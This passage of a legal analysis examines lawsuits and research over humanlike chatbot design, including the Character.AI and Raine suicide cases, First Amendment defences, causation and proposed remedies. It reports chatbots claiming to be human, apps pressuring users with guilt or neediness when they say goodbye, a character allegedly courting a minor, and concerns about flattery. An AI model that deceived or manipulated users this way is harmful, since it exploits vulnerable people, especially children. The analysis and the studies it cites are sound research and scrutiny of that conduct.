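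FIRE and Goldman both rely on *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard* (2025), which a federal court in Illinois decided a month before Conway's order. Conway did not discuss the case. The plaintiffs claimed that the gaming platform Roblox was addictive. The judge rejected their claims on First Amendment grounds, reasoning that "addictive" seemed to be another word for "engaging" and that speech does not lose protection by being effective. The plaintiffs said the companies could have fixed the defective features without changing any content, but the judge compared this to forbidding authors to end chapters on cliffhangers.

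The cliffhanger is a good analogy for a chatbot's hesitations because both are matters of pacing. It works less well for a character that denies being software, since a cliffhanger does not mislead readers about what a book is. The Illinois judge also stressed that the algorithms had generated words and images that their "human creators intended", but whether this is true of a language model's output is disputed.

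FIRE warns that if AI output were not speech, a government could forbid chatbots to criticise officials, and people could not sue over chatbot defamation, since only speech can defame. This is a strong reason not to exclude all AI output from the First Amendment. But a court could accept it and still hold a company liable for some of the ways its app interacts with children. FIRE itself compares the Daenerys chatbot to an impersonator in costume, and the First Amendment would do little to protect an adult in costume who courted a 14-year-old in private.

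FIRE also fears that companies would limit their chatbots' output to what suits the most sensitive users, as the judge in *Davidson* feared would happen with music. The risk is smaller with chatbots, because a record company sells the same recording to everyone, while a chatbot company generates a separate reply for each user and can apply different settings to a child's account. The constitutional problem remains, though, because minors have speech rights too, and in *Brown* the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling them violent video games.

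### The request for an early appeal

A defendant in federal court usually can't appeal until the case ends. A judge can allow an earlier appeal if a debatable legal question controls the case and answering it could end the case sooner. Character Technologies asked for an early appeal, and the outside groups' briefs supported that request.

Conway found the amicus briefs unhelpful and denied four motions to file them, according to Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025). Garcia's side conceded that the speech questions might be "controversial, important, or potentially influential for courts" (quoted in Mealey's *Family*, 2025) but argued that answering them would do little to advance the case.

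Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal in July 2025. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would continue even if the appeals court reversed her, and that the court could not review her ruling without examining Garcia's factual allegations. The first reason suggests that she expected some claims to survive even if the output were speech, whereas FIRE had argued that the speech question might end the whole case. The parties then settled, so the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, never considered the speech question.

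### The plaintiffs' arguments

Garcia's lawyers first argue that output without human intent is not expression. A language model picks each word by probability, and they say no person means anything by the result. Anika Collier Navaroli makes the same argument in *Does AI have speech rights?*, published in Columbia Journalism Review, relying on a 2021 paper in which Emily Bender and her co-authors wrote that such text "is not grounded in communicative intent".

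Garcia borrowed the intent requirement from cases about expressive conduct, such as flag burning, in which judges ask whether a person meant to convey a message. Conway agreed with the defendants that this test was designed for conduct, but added that words must also be expressive to count as speech. A version of Garcia's argument therefore remained available.

The argument is weakest on the humanlike manner itself, because the plaintiffs' wider case depends on showing that the company chose that manner deliberately. In testimony to the Senate, Garcia (2025) said that the companies "designed chatbots to blur the line between human and machine", and that Shazeer had boasted the app would "replace your mom". FIRE quotes a similar passage from her complaint, in which she blames the defendants' "deliberate programming decisions" for what the characters said. A plaintiff could reply that intending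 to keep users hooked is different from intending to tell them something. Slot machine designers also choose lights and sounds carefully, but few people would call them a message.

Second, the plaintiffs argue that design, such as leaving out an age check, is conduct. The Supreme Court has long allowed general rules about conduct to burden speech incidentally. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), it upheld a protester's conviction for burning his draft card because the government's interest in the cards had nothing to do with his message.

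FIRE answers that courts refuse to separate making speech from the speech itself. In *Anderson v. City of Hermosa Beach* (2010), the Ninth Circuit protected the process of tattooing along with the tattoo. But that principle does little to protect a missing age check, which creates no speech. The plaintiffs' argument is harder to make about a chatbot's affection and hesitation, because *O'Brien* does not cover liability for what a message conveys. The distinction between design and expression is also weakest for those features.

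The third argument, deception, does not depend on how speech is defined. The First Amendment does not protect fraud or, under *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), misleading commercial speech. Conway allowed Garcia's claim under Florida's law against deceptive trade practices, even though it had to meet the stricter pleading standard for fraud. Conway cited characters that insist they are real people and others labelled as psychologists or therapists. She noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that Sewell believed the therapists held licences, but found it enough that he allegedly believed the characters were real.

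Goldman objects that these statements are not marketing. He regards the claims to be human as editorial content and the therapist labels as something closer to gameplay. He has a point about characters that stay in role during a story, since nobody thinks an actor playing a doctor is committing fraud. His objection is much less convincing when a user steps out of the story to ask whether they are talking to a real person and the app answers yes.

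The deception argument is also hard to reconcile with the first one. If the output communicates nothing, it is hard to see how it can contain a false claim. The plaintiffs could answer that things other than speech can deceive, as a rolled-back odometer does. The bigger limitation is that a deception claim covers a chatbot that says it is human, and perhaps the typing dots, but would not stop an openly artificial character from professing love.

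### The Florida State University suits

In May 2026 the widow of a man killed in the 2025 Florida State University (FSU) shooting sued OpenAI in federal court. Her complaint in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* alleges that the company "knew this would happen", according to Martin's *The widow of a man killed in a Florida mass shooting* (2026). She also alleges that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when police might need to investigate a user's plans, PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports. Reese Gourley, a survivor, also sued OpenAI in August, according to Cross's *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (2026).

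By October the widow was arguing that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The word "conduct" suggests the plaintiffs' second argument, which fits her claim about a missing alert system fairly well because she alleges that OpenAI failed to act on what a user typed. Her claim about the answers themselves is more vulnerable to a First Amendment defence, because the older media cases favour OpenAI there. *Rice* would help her only if she could show something like the publisher's conceded intent to assist criminals.

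No court appears to have ruled yet on the speech defence in these cases. A federal judge sent the State of Florida's suit against OpenAI back to state court in September, but only because the federal court lacked jurisdiction, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

The shooting cases may also end without settling the First Amendment question. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the court agrees, it can dismiss the claims under ordinary injury law without deciding that question, as the appeals court did in the *Dungeons & Dragons* case.

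## What must plaintiffs still prove, and what would have to change if they won?

Even if a court treats a chatbot as a product and rejects the free speech defence, the plaintiff must still prove that the chatbot's humanlike design caused the harm. Causation is now a central dispute in *Raine v. OpenAI*.

### Proving that the design caused the harm

California juries ask whether a defect was a "substantial factor" in the harm, so it need not be the only cause. An earlier illness does not defeat the claim either, because a defendant is liable even if the person it injured was unusually vulnerable. But the plaintiff must show that the defect itself, not just the product as a whole, was a substantial factor in the harm.

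*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines harm by comparing a user's life with two alternatives: one without the chatbot and one with a more responsibly designed chatbot. A design-defect claim depends on the second comparison. If Matthew and Maria Raine blame ChatGPT's humanlike manner, they have to show that a less humanlike ChatGPT would have made a difference to their son Adam, not just that he might have lived if he had never used it.

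A suicide makes causation harder to prove, because courts have traditionally treated it as the person's own decision, which breaks the causal link to the defendant's conduct. A California appeals court made an exception in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960) for negligence that leaves someone unable to control the suicidal impulse. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, expects courts to decide causation case by case, because many factors influence suicides.

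The plaintiff also has to show that the chatbot's humanlike manner, and not just the content of its replies, contributed to the harm. If a reply encouraged self-harm, a jury could blame the content and find that a colder chatbot would have done the same damage. The plaintiff's best answer is that the manner made the reply persuasive, or had already drawn the user away from people who could have helped. Chat logs may support that account better than any experiment, since they show what the user confided and whom he stopped talking to.

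### OpenAI's answer to the Raines

In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but said that a full reading of his chats shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI says Adam told the chatbot that he had had significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. The company also says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

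OpenAI blames Adam's "failure to heed warnings" and other people's failure to respond to his distress (1001rss, *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*). It also says he broke its terms of use, which required parental permission and banned self-harm content and getting around safety measures (Gizmodo). The terms also state that use of ChatGPT is "at your sole risk" (Stocktwits, *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*).

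The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else" and that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way the company programmed it to act. The family also accuses OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

The 100 referrals are OpenAI's strongest evidence, but they also help the family. They show that ChatGPT gave warnings and that Adam didn't act on them. They also show that it repeatedly detected danger and continued the conversations, which the safer design the Raines propose would have ended. They don't show whether ChatGPT's manner had made Adam prefer it to the people it was referring him to.

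The terms of use are a weaker defence. California's Supreme Court held in *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964) that a seller can't use a contract to escape strict liability for injuries. A teenager who ignores the rules is also a foreseeable user. Adam's own conduct could still reduce an award. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), the same court let juries divide responsibility between the maker of a defective product and a careless user.

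### What the experiments have found

Scientific evidence can help a plaintiff show that humanlike design is capable of causing harm, but much of the early research can't do this. One study of 582 posts by users of Replika, a companion app, found people who felt obliged to look after their chatbot's supposed needs. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that posts users chose to write about mental health can't establish how common such dependence is or what caused it. Randomised trials are more useful because chance decides who gets the humanlike version.

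*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial closest to the plaintiffs' theory. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and "relationship-seeking". The warm versions joked, simulated emotion, claimed to have lived experiences and confided in the user. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

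People given the warm versions were 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependency. But the warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional health, with an estimated difference of zero and a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations.

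This evidence supports the claim that companies can build attachment into a chatbot, but not the claim that the attachment makes people ill. The sample is also too small to tell us much about rare injuries. Even if none of the 2,028 people suffered a particular injury, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 700, which would mean thousands of injured people on an app with millions of users.

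Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a four-week trial for OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an emotionally engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Users of the engaging voice were slightly less lonely than text users and less emotionally dependent (a regression coefficient of −0.11, on a scale from 1 to 5). This is evidence against the claim that humanlike features are harmful in themselves.

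OpenAI can cite that result, but the researchers compared people who spent equal time with the chatbot, and the engaging voice led people to spend longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. If a humanlike voice does harm by keeping people talking, this comparison leaves out part of the harm. The advantage of both voices also faded with heavy use, and people who used any version longer were lonelier and more dependent. The researchers didn't control how long people talked, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

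This trial differs from the lawsuits most in how much people used chatbots. Its heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, about an eighth of the 3.7 hours a day that Adam Raine allegedly spent.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 200 farewells to each of six companion apps. Five of the apps responded to an average of 37% of the farewells with guilt, neediness or some other pressure to stay. Character.AI's rate was 26.5%. The researchers then had 1,161 American adults chat with a bot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. People sent an average of 3.6 more messages when the bot replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing", compared with 0.23 when it replied with a polite farewell.

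Plaintiffs can use this as evidence that some chatbot replies keep people from leaving. But the extra time was little more than a minute, and the most effective line was a teaser of the kind television hosts use. The bot's claim to exist only for the user is much closer to what Garcia complains about, but it added only 0.7 messages. The researchers attribute the longer chats to curiosity and anger, not to enjoyment or guilt.

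None of these trials comes close to showing that humanlike design causes death or serious injury, and no ethical trial could test that directly. The participants were mostly ordinary adults in brief daily sessions, while the best-known suits involve teenagers who used chatbots for hours. A plaintiff will need expert witnesses to connect the trial findings to the harm alleged in the suit, and probably the companies' own data on heavy users.

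### Would the safer designs work?

An award of damages doesn't require a company to redesign its product, although the company may do so to avoid another suit. To force a change, plaintiffs need a court order or a settlement. *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out what such an order might contain, drawing on nearly 100 earlier remedies in cases about technology, tobacco and other industries. Four of the eight authors work for Tech Justice Law, so the paper is also a guide to what the plaintiffs are likely to ask for.

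The report recommends banning design features that contributed to the harm. Where a ban for everyone would go too far, it recommends safer default settings, including a default version for minors "without human-mimicking features". It prefers defaults to optional controls because few people change their settings. A settlement has already made Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, turn off voice and text chat for children by default. But the report cites a youth advocacy group's proposed bill, not an experiment, for the claim that minors need a chatbot without humanlike features.

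**Disclosure.** A notice that the user is talking to software has few drawbacks beyond some lost immersion in role-play, but it may also have almost no effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which 98% of people who saw no label already knew they had talked to a chatbot. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce its influence. A notice that an app is designed to keep users talking might therefore do more than a notice that it is AI, though this is a guess based on a study of persuasion.

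**Typing cues.** Users would lose nothing if the three moving dots were replaced, but the trials described here don't isolate the dots' effect. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, varied a chatbot's reply speed together with its name, icon and tone, and separately varied its warmth, among 2,400 people in six countries. The most humanlike version engaged people slightly more (by 0.25 standard deviations) but did not make them trust it more. The chats lasted about five minutes and covered subjects such as food. The experiment in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) did include "thinking dots", but varied them together with names, pictures and conversational style in a decision-support chatbot.

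Kirk's trial suggests that limiting chatbots' affection would reduce users' attachment. Participants found the warm versions more engaging by 7 points out of 100, but no more helpful, and the gap in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. That is good evidence against OpenAI, whose users mostly want help with tasks. Character Technologies could reply that its users come for the characters, and that 76% of participants in an earlier survey by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues wanted chatbots to be *more* humanlike. A narrower rule against pleading with users who are trying to leave looks much easier to defend. Flourish, a wellness service and the sixth app in the farewell study, never pleaded in 200 attempts.

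**Memory.** Chapman and colleagues also suggest limiting what chatbots remember, and the Raines blame ChatGPT's memory for part of Adam's attachment. The evidence on this point favours OpenAI. When Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot that could see their earlier conversations, this had little effect on attachment.

**Age limits** would protect minors, the group that most worries the courts, but they would also shut out teenagers who use the apps harmlessly and make adults prove their age. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s, so the change is feasible, though Kentucky alleges that children still get in with a false birthdate. Age limits also would not protect adults such as the plaintiff Jacob Irwin.

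The argument for session breaks is that heavier users had worse outcomes in Fang's trial, but the worse outcomes may have led to the heavier use. Breaks would irritate people in the middle of long tasks, and none of these trials tested whether breaks help.

How a company carries out a court-ordered change also matters. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examined twelve open-source AI agent projects and found that whether a limit holds depends on whether program code enforces it or it is only stated in a written instruction to the model. If a court ordered "less affection," the company might just add a line to the model's instructions. Chapman and colleagues propose an independent monitor and continuing experiments that withhold a feature from some users, which could show whether an ordered change worked. An order that restricts what a chatbot may say would also face the First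 Amendment objections already described.

### Suing for deception instead

A deception claim avoids several of these problems because it is about whether a company misled consumers. The plaintiff usually doesn't have to prove that a chatbot is a product or that a safer design existed. In Florida, the plaintiff must show that the company's conduct would probably mislead a reasonable consumer. But Florida's deceptive practices law excludes claims for personal injury or death, so Garcia's claim over characters that insisted they were real people could not have compensated her for her son's death.

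State attorneys general don't have to prove why a particular child died, because they can seek penalties and court orders on behalf of the public. They do need evidence of misleading conduct. Chapman and colleagues note that a New Mexico jury has already ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers and endangering children.

Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders on 8 January 2026. The complaint, Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), calls the chatbots "defective by design", which is product liability language, but it also accuses the company of deceptive and unfair practices. The state alleges that the app offers a "faux interpersonal interaction" to children who can't tell real friends from artificial ones, and that the company called child safety a "top priority" while exposing children to sexual and violent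 conversations.

Kentucky also quotes the company's help page, which said that characters "are good at pretending to be real". The quote shows that the company meant the characters to seem human, but it also gives the company a decent defense against a charge of deception, because the company told users that the characters were pretending. Kentucky would reply that children don't read help pages. The company's bankruptcy should not stop the case, since a state can usually keep enforcing its consumer laws against a bankrupt company, although it can't collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy process.

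Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, thinks the suit likely gives other plaintiffs a model to follow and shows legislators what they might ban. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October with separate suits that share lawyers and long identical passages. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states accuse OpenAI of creating a false appearance of safety through its nonprofit status, an unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and an age rating of 12 or 13 and over. The states also object to claims that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable" and to the collection of children's data.

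These eight suits allege that OpenAI misled people to keep them engaged and dependent, and the chatbot's imitation of human emotion helps explain that motive. The states could win by proving that the safety claims were false, without the court having to decide whether a humanlike manner is wrong. That makes their suits easier to win than the families' suits, but less useful as precedents on humanlike design.

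A claim that a chatbot's humanlike manner itself deceives people would need different evidence. Since nearly everyone knows they are talking to a chatbot, the false belief would have to be subtler, for example that the software has feelings. Kirk's trial provides some support for this. After a month with the warm versions, participants were about 5 points out of 100 more inclined to believe that AI is truly conscious, although most still did not believe it.

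### New laws

California has adopted part of the plaintiffs' theory by statute. Feng and colleagues note that in October 2025 it enacted SB 243, which sets disclosure and safety requirements for companion chatbots. The law defines a companion chatbot partly by its "anthropomorphic features" and its ability to sustain a relationship, but it doesn't ban either. An operator must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

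People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law leaves other claims intact, so a company that complies can still face a product liability suit. The law's main tools, notices and break reminders, are among the changes least supported by evidence.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the product question by classing AI systems as products. It would also create a federal claim for defective design and failure to warn, but plaintiffs would still have to prove causation. The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, when Durbin leaves the Senate. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, say it is still unclear what form the party's work on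 AI will take.

The European Union has gone further with a new product liability directive that expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as death and physical injury. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. This presumption would help with the hardest part of the American families' cases, but the directive doesn't apply in American courts. It also doesn't remove the dispute over design and expression, because its preamble says that information is not a product.
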